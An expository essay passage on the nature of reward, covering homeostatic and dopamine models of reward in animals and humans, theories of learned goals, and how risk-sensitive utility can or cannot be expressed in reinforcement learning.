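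Rats did something similar in a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe. Each day, a distinctive cue came before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The fall in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

Explaining injected food requires the extra assumption that an animal estimates a meal's effect from taste and smell, because it can't wait for digestion. If $\hat K$ is the estimate, the reward is $D(H) - D(H + \hat K)$, while the body changes by the true amount $K$. The assumption accounts for a 1969 experiment by David McFarland, in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. Those that received the water in the mouth kept pecking until they had had enough, but those that received it through a tube into the stomach never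 took up pecking, because water they couldn't taste had an estimated effect of zero.

Estimates can also be too high. Saccharin tastes as if it contains energy, so animals seek it even though it does nothing for their hunger. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus $T$ to the reward for each portion of size $K$. When the drive is the square of the deviation, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$. With portions of 1 unit and a bonus of 2, the animal eats until it is one unit above the original set point. The equivalence between reward and bodily stability therefore holds only if the animal's estimates are right on average.

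The theory applies only to rewards that correspond to something the body regulates. Keramati and Gutkin do not settle how to extend it to rewards such as companionship or novelty, and they acknowledge that a parent may sacrifice its own survival for its young.

### Stored value and present need

An animal could use its current needs to value each outcome, or it could act on the value it stored in the past. Researchers tell these possibilities apart by changing the animal's needs after training and then testing it without delivering the outcome, so that it can't learn anything new during the test.

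*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) recounts an experiment that Bernard Balleine published in 1992. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let one group eat its fill, kept the other hungry, and gave both groups access to the lever, which no longer delivered food. The two groups pressed equally often. When the lever delivered food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had only ever eaten this food while hungry, and apparently had to taste it while full to learn that it was no longer worth the effort.

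A LessWrong post, *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, describes the same result with thirst. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did prefer the lever.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found the opposite with salt. They trained 12 rats with metal levers that came out of the wall as a sound played. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and some pressed themselves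 against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected drugs that make the brain respond as if the body is short of sodium, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid, and the rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, sniffed it and nibbled it. They hadn't yet tasted salt in their new state, so they couldn't have learned that they would like it. They treated the sugar lever as before and ignored the third one. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

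The sample was small, and Robinson and Berridge note that the rats' experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for them to want another lever. But general excitement about levers can't explain the result, because the rats ignored the third lever.

### What the salt experiment rules out

A temporal-difference learner that stores a single number for the salt lever would fail this test. The number would be negative after training and stay negative until the learner had new experience. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, propose that the brain adjusts the stored number when the animal meets the cue. For salt, the adjusted reward is $r + \log \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is 1 in the state in which the animal learned and increases with its need for salt. If $r = -2$ and $\kappa = 20$, the result is about 1. Multiplying $r$ by $\kappa$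 wouldn't work, because the result would still be negative.

The homeostatic model can also produce the reversal if the rat remembers that the lever predicts salt, not just something bad. With the squared drive, the same reward function gives one unit of salt a value of −1 for a rat at its set point and 5 for a rat with a deficit of 3, because only the state of the body has changed.

So the experiment rules out a fixed reward for each event, but not a fixed function of the event and the state of the body. Reinforcement learning's standard reply is that reward is such a function, and Langdon, Song and Niv (2019), in *Uncovering the 'state'*, list satiety and tiredness among the things an agent's state can include. Juechems and Summerfield accept this reply for hunger but find it strained for moods and moral attitudes. A hamburger may be worth less to someone nervous about an exam, or to a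 committed vegetarian, but it seems odd to call their nerves or principles part of the environment.

Mathematically, the reply works just as well for principles as for hunger, but it doesn't explain how an agent can have the right reward for a state it has never been in. The rats' reward function must already have covered sodium deficiency, which suggests they inherited that part.

Balleine's rats presumably also inherited the tendency to find food less attractive when full, but it didn't affect their lever pressing until they ate. The LessWrong post suggests that the difference may depend on how close the outcome is. The salt lever appeared only eight seconds before the salt, whereas a rat that pressed Balleine's lever still had to walk to the food tray and open a flap. In that study, hunger and fullness affected flap opening at once, without the rats having to taste the food again. The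 psychologist Anthony Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon and was later sick from too much wine. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt ill only when he got close to the stalls.

Later experiments support the idea that delay matters, but the salt and food studies also differ in that one used a cue and the other an action, and a need for salt may involve its own inherited mechanism. Together, the two studies show that an animal can respond to its present needs in one part of a task and to stored values in another. An observer who fits one reward function to all the animal's behaviour may get a function that describes neither its present needs nor its stored values.

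### Axioms for a brain signal

If organisms compute reward, some signal in the brain should carry the result. Most research has focused on dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release. In the 1990s, researchers found that the activity of dopamine neurons resembled the temporal-difference error: the neurons fired more when a reward was better than predicted and less when it was worse. The signal also depends on the body's needs. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level, but after the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did.

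These results are hard to interpret because nobody can observe a reward or a prediction directly. A researcher usually picks a learning model, calculates its prediction errors and looks for brain activity that correlates with them. But as *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (2026) points out, different learning models can produce highly correlated prediction errors, so a good fit doesn't show which model is right.

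Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, approached the problem as von Neumann and Morgenstern approached utility. They asked which patterns in the data would have to hold if the signal were a prediction error for some reward function, whatever that function was. Let $\delta(z, p)$ be the signal when a person receives prize $z$ from lottery $p$. The axioms are:

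- Prizes keep their order. If $z$ gives a stronger signal than $z'$ when both come from one lottery, it does so for every lottery that can yield both.
- Lotteries keep their order. If a prize gives a stronger signal when it comes from $p$ than when it comes from $q$, so does every other prize that both can yield.
- Certain prizes give equal signals. A person who expects a prize for sure and gets it has no prediction error, however good the prize is.

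*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) sets out the case of two prizes, where the axioms hold exactly when the data fit some prediction error. The data fit if each prize can be assigned a reward and each lottery a predicted reward so that the signal rises with the reward received, falls with the reward predicted, and takes one fixed value whenever the two are equal.

Suppose a person can win or lose \$5, and we count a win as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0. The table compares the prediction error with a signal that measures only surprise, the size of the error without its sign.

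| Chance of winning | Error after a win | Error after a loss | Surprise after a win | Surprise after a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The prediction error is always higher after a win than after a loss, and it falls after both as the chance of winning rises. The surprise signal, by contrast, is stronger after a win when winning is unlikely, but stronger after a loss when winning is likely. As the chance of winning rises, the surprise signal falls after a win and rises after a loss.

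In *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) applied the axioms to measurements of human brain activity. They found that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula didn't, so it can't be a prediction error for any reward function. They suggest that it might reflect how much an outcome stands out, good or bad.

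The axioms are demanding because one study has to satisfy all of them. A common brain-wave measure is the difference between the responses to winning and losing. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* explains why this measure can't test the second axiom. In the table, the difference between the errors after a win and after a loss is 1 in every row, so it doesn't show that both errors fall.

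Passing the test does not by itself show that the brain contains a utility function. If a signal satisfies the axioms, any increasing transformation of it does too, so the axioms establish an order but not a scale. With only two prizes, there is also no utility curve to find, because their utilities can always be set to 0 and 1. To test whether the signal follows utility rather than just the amount of money or juice, researchers need at least three amounts and an independent measure of the utility of each.

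### Utility curves and dopamine

In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) used two monkeys' choices under risk to measure how they valued different amounts of juice. The monkeys preferred gambles to sure amounts when the amounts were small and avoided gambles when they were large, so their utility curves got steeper at first and then flatter. The curves also predicted which sure amounts the monkeys would treat as equal to new gambles.

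The researchers then recorded from dopamine neurons. If the neurons respond to the amount of juice, an extra tenth of a millilitre should have the same effect whatever the starting amount, but if they respond to utility, it should have the most effect where the utility curve is steepest. Suppose the utilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 millilitres are 0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. A monkey faces a fair gamble between two neighbouring amounts and gets the larger one.

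| Gamble (ml) | Error in juice (ml) | Error in utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 or 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 or 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Stauffer and colleagues found that the responses followed marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more juice, as in the last column. This is better evidence than the imaging test gave that a reward signal in the brain can have the same shape as an economist's utility function. Expected utility theory concerns only choices, so it didn't require this match.

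The result comes from only two animals and one kind of reward, and it concerns single deliveries of juice, not how rewards add up over time. Juechems and Summerfield point out that experimenters usually stop when a monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work, so a typical session covers only part of the range of needs a free animal would experience.

The monkeys' choices are also a problem for the drive function. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, each extra unit of juice below the set point gives less reward than the last, so the formula predicts that a thirsty monkey will always avoid fair gambles for juice. These monkeys sought such gambles when the amounts were small. Keramati and Gutkin say that a more general drive function might be necessary, but a function that researchers can reshape to fit any pattern of choices explains less.

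### Goals as set points

On the simplest account, evolution built the reward function. This works for food, water and pain, but people also spend years trying to prove theorems or climb mountains. De Font-Reaulx (2026) objects in *Evidentialism about Reward* that, on this account, science and love are only means to stimulating inherited reward signals. The best possible life would then be spent wireheading, that is, pressing a button to trigger those signals. Yet people regard similar compulsive behaviour, such as endless scrolling on a phone, as a problem and can sometimes resist it.

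Juechems and Summerfield extend the homeostatic model to goals. In their view, people learn new set points for things such as money, health or moral worth, and an event is rewarding if it brings them closer to those set points. A person tries to keep several quantities in balance instead of maximizing a single total. If someone is 3 units short of both food and water, one unit of each reduces the straight-line distance to the set point from 4.24 to 2.83, while two units of food reduce it only to 3.16. The model also reflects that people keep what they earn. Food becomes stored energy and wages become savings, whereas points in a standard reinforcement learning task vanish as soon as the agent receives them.

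Experiments show that people can learn from almost arbitrary goals. In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) asked people to learn which key to press for each of six pictures. A correct answer earned a point in some blocks and, in others, produced an abstract image that the screen had just labelled as the goal. The 54 participants in the first analysis learned from the images, but less well than from points, and they did worse as the number of goal images increased from one to four. In a second experiment, with 51 participants, people learned better when a simple rule such as "all goal images are purple" separated the goals from the other images.

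Molinaro and Collins conclude that people first hold a new reward function in working memory and later replace it with a simpler rule. But the experiments don't show that anyone valued the images for their own sake. Rigoli points out that participants in laboratory tasks generally may follow the instructions only to feel competent or to please the experimenter. The images would then be a means to some other reward.

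Juechems and Summerfield's view also risks a regress. If people learn new goals, something must determine which goals are worth learning, and if that is another goal, something must determine why that goal is worth having. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is a serious problem for the view.

### Learned rewards

Rigoli avoids the regress by starting from inherited rewards and identifying processes that add new ones. Besides food, sex and the avoidance of pain, the inherited rewards include company and novelty, because very young children seek both even when they gain nothing else from it.

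Conditioned reinforcement is one process that adds rewards. Rats that have repeatedly seen a light before receiving food will later press a lever just to turn on the light. They might do this because they expect food to follow, so Rigoli relies on a 2005 study by Parkinson and colleagues that tested this explanation. After rats had learned that a cue predicted sugar water, the experimenters paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever for the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

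A temporal-difference learner that stores a value for the cue would also go on pressing, because nothing has happened after the cue to lower that value. Its reward function would be unchanged, and only its prediction would be out of date. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by repeatedly showing the cue without sugar water, which should make an outdated prediction fade but not a true reward. The result also contrasts with the salt experiment, in which the value of the cue changed as soon as the rats' needs did.

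Rigoli's other process is imitation. People adopt the goals they see others pursue, as well as the methods. This could be useful even when the learner doesn't understand what the goal is for, because it passes on what others have found out and makes cooperation easier. If Rigoli is right, a person's reward function depends partly on whom they grew up with, and an economist who treats tastes as fixed leaves out part of the explanation.

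### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx argues that these theories use one quantity for two purposes. In standard reinforcement learning, reward both trains the agent and defines its goal. De Font-Reaulx suggests that in people, the inherited reward signal serves only for learning. It is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind is trying to obtain. Similarly, the signal from the eye is evidence about how far away an object is, but people don't aim to produce a particular pattern on the retina.

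In the formal version, a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines the basic value $u_\theta(s, a, s')$ of each step. The agent has to use Bayes' rule to infer $\theta$ from its reward signals, much as the cleaning agent used its sensor to infer whether the room was clean.

Suppose a child tries an unfamiliar fruit whose basic value is equally likely to be 1 or 0. A good fruit tastes sweet 90% of the time and a worthless one 30% of the time. After a sweet taste, the probability that the fruit is good is $0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75$. If the child then learns that someone had injected the fruit with sweetener, which would have made it taste sweet either way, the probability returns to 0.5. An agent for which sweetness was itself the reward would have no reason to change its mind. Likewise, De Font-Reaulx's agent has no interest in wireheading, because a signal it produces artificially carries no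 information about basic value.

Ordinary temporal-difference learning, which doesn't use Bayes' rule, also converges to the right values in simple environments if the signal for each step equals that step's basic value on average. It fails if the signal is consistently wrong, for instance if basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Reflection can sometimes correct the error, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

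The weak point of de Font-Reaulx's account is its definition of basic value. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role, as whatever quantity a mind estimates and is motivated by, and says that it need not correspond to anything in the world. A man called Kurt might organize his whole life around holiness even if there is no such thing. But calling a signal misleading assumes that there is a true value for it to misrepresent, and the proof that learning converges also assumes a true value. If nothing makes Kurt's beliefs about holiness true or false, it is unclear what could count as misleading evidence for him. Keramati and Gutkin's account of animals avoids this difficulty, because whether saccharin contains energy is a matter of fact.

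## Whether attitudes to risk survive a sum of rewards

The monkeys that gambled for juice made one choice at a time, so a single utility curve over amounts of juice could describe their attitude to risk. In a problem with many steps the rewards add up, and anyone who wants a cautious agent has to decide whether to apply the curve to each reward before adding them or to the total. The two options produce different agents, and reinforcement learning easily accommodates only a curve on each reward.

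### Bending each reward or bending the total

Suppose the curve is the square root and a coin toss decides what an agent receives over two days. Under plan A, the agent gets 4 on one day, chosen by the coin, and nothing on the other. Under plan B, it gets 4 on both days if the coin lands heads and nothing on either day if it lands tails. If the curve applies to each reward, both plans give an even chance of $\sqrt4 = 2$ on each day, so both are worth $1 + 1 = 2$. If the curve applies to the total, plan A is worth $\sqrt4 = 2$, because the total is always 4, and plan B is worth only $\tfrac12\sqrt8 \approx 1.41$. An agent that applies the curve to each reward is therefore indifferent to whether its risks on different days offset each other or add up.

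The same curve also makes that agent dislike uneven rewards, as in additive expected utility in economics. The agent values a reward of 4 on each of two days at 4, but a reward of 8 on one day and nothing on the other at 2.83. This makes sense for meals, but the total is the more natural choice for money or points that the agent can keep.

When the curve is applied to the total, however, the best action can depend on the rewards already received. Skalse and Abate illustrate caution with a choice between 5 for sure and a gamble that pays 11 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, which averages 5.5. The table shows the expected square root of the total when this choice is the agent's last.

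| Reward already collected | Take the sure 5 | Take the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 |
| 10.125 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 100 | 10.25 | 10.27 |

An agent takes the sure 5 if it starts with nothing, but takes the gamble if it already has 100. Between 100 and 111 the square root is almost a straight line, so the richer agent is nearly indifferent to risk and chooses the higher average. If the state doesn't record past reward, a policy that depends only on the state must get one of these cases wrong.

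A designer who applies the square root to each reward as a shortcut avoids this problem but gets an agent that is much too timid. The agent values the sure 5 at 2.24 and the gamble at 1.66, so it takes the sure 5 every time. Over a hundred such choices it collects 500, and the square root of 500 is 22.4. An agent that gambled every time would collect 550 on average, with a standard deviation of 55, and the square root of its total would average about 23.4. Someone who is cautious about the total should therefore prefer gambling every time to never gambling.

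### No other reward function fits the curve

Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards share a discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no second reward function can have a return equal to the square root or logarithm of the first one's return, or to the quadratic and exponential functions of it that economists often use. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem holds for discount factors below 0.5, but practitioners rarely go that low.

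Suppose there is no discounting, and we want to replace each step's reward so that the new rewards add up to the square root of the original total. A step with a reward of 4 must get a new reward of $\sqrt4 = 2$, since it may happen alone. Two such steps then add up to 4, but the square root of their original total is $\sqrt8 \approx 2.83$. This replacement works for a curve $f$ with $f(0) = 0$ only if $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$ for all rewards $x$ and $y$, and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are straight lines.

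The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state, the state determines how much reward the agent has collected, so a designer can choose rewards to fit any utility curve. Skalse and Abate consider this exception of little use because the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the same rewards could produce different behaviour in another environment.

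### Statistics that a recursion can compute

Even if no Markov reward adds up to the utility of an agent's total reward, the agent might be able to find the expected utility by working backwards. Distributional reinforcement learning looks promising for this because it learns the probabilities of different returns, not just their average. In practice, it has to summarize each distribution by a finite list of statistics. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call such a list Bellman closed if a single formula, valid in every MDP, gives the statistics' values for a state from the immediate reward, the discount factor and their values for the possible next states.

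The mean is Bellman closed by itself, which is what the ordinary Bellman equation expresses. The mean square is closed only together with the mean. If the immediate reward is $r$ and the return from the next state is $G'$, then

$$E\big[(r + \gamma G')^2\big] = r^2 + 2\gamma r\,E[G'] + \gamma^2 E\big[(G')^2\big],$$

and the middle term requires the mean.

The median isn't closed, meaning that a state's median return can't always be calculated from the median returns of the states that follow it. Suppose the next state is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4, Y always yields 10, and there is no discounting or immediate reward. If X always yields 0, the overall median is 0. If X instead yields 0 with probability 0.6 and 20 otherwise, its median is still 0, but the overall median rises to 10.

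Rowland and colleagues study statistics that are expected values of some function of the return. They prove that with discounting, essentially the only closed lists of such statistics are lists of moments, which are the averages of the return, its square, its cube and so on. No finite closed list of such statistics can include the expected square root of the return. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) extends the result to other statistics. The maximum and minimum can be closed, which fits the very cautious planner who values tomorrow at its worst outcome, but a quantile cannot, even if other statistics are added to the list.

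Quantiles of the return can be learned approximately. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, returns lie between −10 and 10, and Rowland and colleagues prove that a standard method tracking $K$ quantiles has an average error of at most $640/K$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 therefore takes 6,400 quantiles, although they note that learned distributions are often accurate in practice. Other methods can do much worse. When they learned expectiles, a family of statistics that includes the mean, by treating the current estimates as if they were possible returns, the estimated spread of returns collapsed towards zero as the updates passed back through a chain of states. Converting the estimates into a full distribution before each update largely fixed this.

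### Objectives that a recursion can maximize

Maximizing a statistic is harder than computing it for a given policy. A recursion can compute the mean square of the total reward, but an agent that wants to maximize it has the same difficulty as the square-root agent, because its best choice depends on what it has already collected. If it is offered a certain 5 or an even chance of 9 or nothing, an agent starting from zero gambles, since the gamble has a mean square of 40.5 and the certain reward only 25. If it has already collected 20, it takes the 5, which gives its total a mean square of 625 instead of 620.5.

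In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask which objectives a recursion on the original state can maximize exactly. They consider problems with a known last step and no discounting, and they let the recursion keep the whole distribution of returns for each action. The recursion works backward from the last step, keeping the action with the best distribution in each state. With square-root utility, it keeps the sure 5 at the last step and discards the gamble, because 2.24 is greater than 1.66. But if the agent arrives with 100, the gamble is the better choice. Knowing the full distribution of future rewards doesn't prevent this mistake, because the best choice also depends on the rewards already received.

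Marthe and colleagues show that this procedure works only if the objective has two properties, one of which is vNM independence. Conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, lacks it. For example, if we average the worst half of outcomes, a sure 0 beats a coin flip between −1 and 2, because the worst half of the coin flip is −1. Now suppose that, whichever option the agent picks, there is an even chance that it gets 2 instead. The worst half of the sure option is still 0, but the worst half of the coin flip is now an equal mixture of −1 and 2, which averages 0.5, so the ranking reverses.

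The other property is that adding the same sure amount to two returns must not reverse their ranking. The square root lacks this one.

Together the properties leave very little room. For a continuous objective, independence means that the agent maximizes the expected value of some function $f$ of its total reward. If adding $c$ to every total never changes the ranking, then $f(x+c)$ and $f(x)$ represent the same preferences, so by the uniqueness part of the vNM theorem

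$$f(x+c) = a(c)\,f(x) + b(c).$$

If $a(c)$ is always 1, $f$ is a straight line; otherwise it is an exponential. Ordinary dynamic programming can handle both cases, so learning whole distributions doesn't let an agent exactly maximize any additional continuous objectives on the original state. Marthe and colleagues think the practical success of distributional methods has other causes, such as more stable learning.

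### Why exponential utility works

Let the utility of a total $G$ be $u(G) = 1 - e^{-\theta G}$, where a larger positive $\theta$ means more caution. If the agent has already collected $w$ and may collect $x$ more, then

$$e^{-\theta(w+x)} = e^{-\theta w}\,e^{-\theta x}.$$

With exponential utility, past rewards multiply the value of every option by the same factor, so they can't affect which one is best. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. The measure of absolute risk aversion is $-u''/u'$, which is $\theta$ for the exponential at any level of wealth, but $1/(2w)$ for the square root. As Bäuerle and Rieder explain in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, the certainty equivalent of a gamble is roughly its mean minus half this measure times its variance. The gamble between 11 and 0 has a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 30.25. For the square-root agent with 100,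 the deduction is only about 0.07, so the certainty equivalent is 5.43, which explains why the agent gambles.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson gave the Bellman equation for exponential utility in 1972. Without discounting it is

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \frac1\theta \ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{-\theta V(s')} \Big\}.$$

The logarithm and the exponentials turn the uncertain future value into its certainty equivalent, which replaces the average in the ordinary equation. With $\theta = 0.1$, the gamble between 11 and 0 is worth 4.06 however much the agent has already collected, so the agent always takes the sure 5. If $\theta$ is below about 0.033, the agent always gambles.

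This seems to conflict with the theorem of Skalse and Abate, which says that exponential utility has no Markov reward. Their theorem assumes a fixed discount factor, however, and a short calculation shows how much depends on that:

$$u(r + G') = \big(1 - e^{-\theta r}\big) + e^{-\theta r}\,u(G').$$

This is a Markov reward plus a multiplier on the future, the same recursion that Bowling and colleagues derived from their five axioms. With $\theta = 0.1$, an original reward of 5 becomes a new reward of 0.39 and multiplies the utility of everything later by 0.61. The agent acts as if each reward might win the game and end it, and as if its goal were to maximize its chance of winning at some point. If the original rewards are never negative, the multiplier never exceeds 1, and the agent satisfies temporal indifference. Negative rewards push the multiplier above 1, which Pitis's axioms and memorylessness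 allow. This attitude to risk can therefore be written as an expected sum of rewards, as long as the multiplier can vary from step to step.

### Discounting forces a choice

The argument breaks down if the agent also discounts the original rewards, because then

$$e^{-\theta(r + \gamma G')} = e^{-\theta r}\,e^{-(\gamma\theta)\,G'}.$$

After one step, the risk parameter for future rewards is $\gamma\theta$ instead of $\theta$, and after two steps it is $\gamma^2\theta$. Suppose the agent can choose between 5 and the gamble at every step, with $\theta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its risk parameter at step $t$ is $0.1 \times 0.9^t$, so it becomes less cautious over time. It takes the sure 5 from step 0 to step 10 and gambles from step 11 onwards, because later rewards count for less and gambling with them risks less. The best policy may therefore have to change with time even if the environment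 doesn't, as Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent reset its step count to 0 at step 11, it would abandon its plan to gamble and take the 5.

Evan Porteus proposed a way around this in 1975, three years before his paper with Kreps. His recursion keeps the same $\theta$ at every step:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \frac\gamma\theta \ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{-\theta V(s')} \Big\}.$$

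A single unchanging policy is now best, but the agent no longer maximizes the expected utility of its discounted return. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets 11 or nothing at step 2, again with $\theta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The recursion gives a value of 3.39 if the agent sees the coin at step 1, and 3.29 if it sees the coin only at step 2. The expected exponential utility of the discounted return is the same in both cases, and equals that of a certain return of 3.49. Porteus's agent would therefore give up some reward to learn the result early, even though it can't act on the information.

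With discounting, a designer who wants exponential caution must give up either the unchanging policy or expected utility over returns. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, use a recursive approach for a wide class of risk measures and cite recursive utility in economics as their motivation. They also connect their recursion to an agent that is unsure of the probabilities and plans for unfavourable ones.

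### Learning the recursion from experience

Until recently, there were planning methods for exponential utility with discounting, but no learning algorithm like Q-learning, the standard method for learning the value of each action from experience. Like temporal-difference learning, Q-learning uses one observed step in place of an average. In Porteus's recursion, this gives a biased estimate, because the recursion takes the logarithm of an average, and averaging the logarithms of single samples gives a different result.

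Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) offer two solutions in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*. One algorithm keeps a second set of estimates, which track the average inside the logarithm and change faster than the values do. The other learns an exponential transformation of the values, so the average is no longer inside a logarithm and a single sample is enough.

In one of their examples, a safe action gives no reward, and a risky one gives 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping the agent in a state with a reward of −10 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that state is worth −100. An agent that maximizes expected return takes the risky action, which is worth 0.92. Under Porteus's recursion with $\theta = 0.1$, the risky action is worth −47.6. The trap state enters the sum as $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so even a 1% chance of it outweighs everything else.

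The paper also says that the recursion's solution equals the expected exponential utility of the discounted return. That is wrong in general, as the example of the coin seen early or late shows. Naskar and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with this one, state that the two objectives can rank policies differently. For tasks that always end and have no negative rewards, they report that the best results under the two objectives differ by at most $K(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is an upper limit on the expected length of the task. If $K$ is 20, this limit is 0.2 for $\gamma = 0.99$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 2, which is uninformative because both results lie between 0 and 1 for such tasks.

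Naskar and colleagues also prove that the error of both algorithms shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ updates, so halving it takes about four times as many updates. They tested the algorithms on a 4-by-12 grid beside a cliff, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −30. The agent slips 2% of the time in the row next to the cliff and never in the top row. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent favoured the short route along the edge, while with either new algorithm, at $\theta = 10$, it favoured safer routes further away. The recursion can therefore produce cautious behaviour, but the limit of $K(1-\gamma)$ doesn't apply to this test because its rewards are negative.

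Other recent papers also use the recursion. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much data a learner needs if it can sample any transition, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies a learner that has only a fixed set of past data.

### Adding past reward to the state

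Exponential utility makes past reward irrelevant by assuming that wealth never affects caution. Bäuerle and Rieder analyse a casino game that shows how strong this assumption is. A gambler decides how much to stake on each of a series of games. Suppose the chance of winning each game is 0.6. A gambler who maximizes expected capital stakes everything every time, and has a 0.6% chance of not being broke after ten games. With a square-root utility, the gambler stakes 38% of current capital each time. With exponential utility and $\theta = 0.1$, the gambler stakes about 2, whether current capital is 10 or a million.

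The square-root gambler causes no trouble for dynamic programming here, because the state of the game already includes its capital. Defenders of reward can make the same move everywhere by adding the reward collected so far, $w$, to the state. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that this is enough for any continuous increasing curve $f$ when there is a last step and no discounting. With $n$ steps left, the best achievable expected utility is

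$$V_n(s, w) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}\big(s',\, w + r(s,a)\big), \qquad V_0(s,w) = f(w).$$

This is an ordinary MDP whose only reward arrives at the end. They trace this way of summarizing the past to papers Kreps published in 1977.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* gives the agent a reward of $f(w') - f(w)$ at each step, where $w$ and $w'$ are the total amounts collected before and after the step. If $f$ is the square root, a payment of 5 is worth 2.24 to an agent with nothing and 0.25 to an agent with 100. The gamble is worth 1.66 and 0.27 on average, so the first agent correctly takes the payment and the second correctly takes the gamble. This is the same change-in-utility reward as before, but the state needs only one extra number, the amount collected so far, instead of the entire history.

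Discounting requires a second extra number, the discount accumulated so far, or a cleverer version of the first. The same paper uses a "stock" $c$, which a reward of $r$ changes to $(c + r)/\gamma$. Dividing by $\gamma$ inflates past rewards at the same rate as discounting shrinks future ones, so the agent can always compare them directly. This works only if some constant $\alpha$ satisfies

$$f(\gamma c) = \alpha f(c) + (1-\alpha) f(0)$$

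for every $c$. The square root passes with $\alpha = \sqrt\gamma$, but the exponential fails. The guarantee for problems without a last step also requires a limit on how steep $f$ can be. The square root is infinitely steep at 0, so the guarantee covers it only when there is a last step.

The stock can also represent goals that ordinary rewards express poorly. With $f(x) = -|x|$, a reward of 1 per apple and a starting stock of −3, an agent does best by collecting exactly three apples. The researchers trained one agent to reach different scores in the video game Pong, and set the target score by changing its starting stock.

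### Rescue or concession

The larger state requires more memory and experience. If a grid has 48 squares and each step gives a whole-number reward from 0 to 10, there are 1,001 possible totals after a hundred steps, which makes up to about 48,000 combinations of square and total. The agent has to learn what to do in each, or generalize between them. When rewards can take any value, the total is continuous. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, note that existing methods for discounted problems typically rely on dividing up this continuous state or approximating the value function.

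The designer also has to decide when to start adding up rewards. An agent that resets its total every morning takes the sure 5, while one that has been counting for a year may gamble. The original reward function doesn't determine which is right. With linear or exponential utility, the starting point doesn't matter, because past rewards don't affect the choice.

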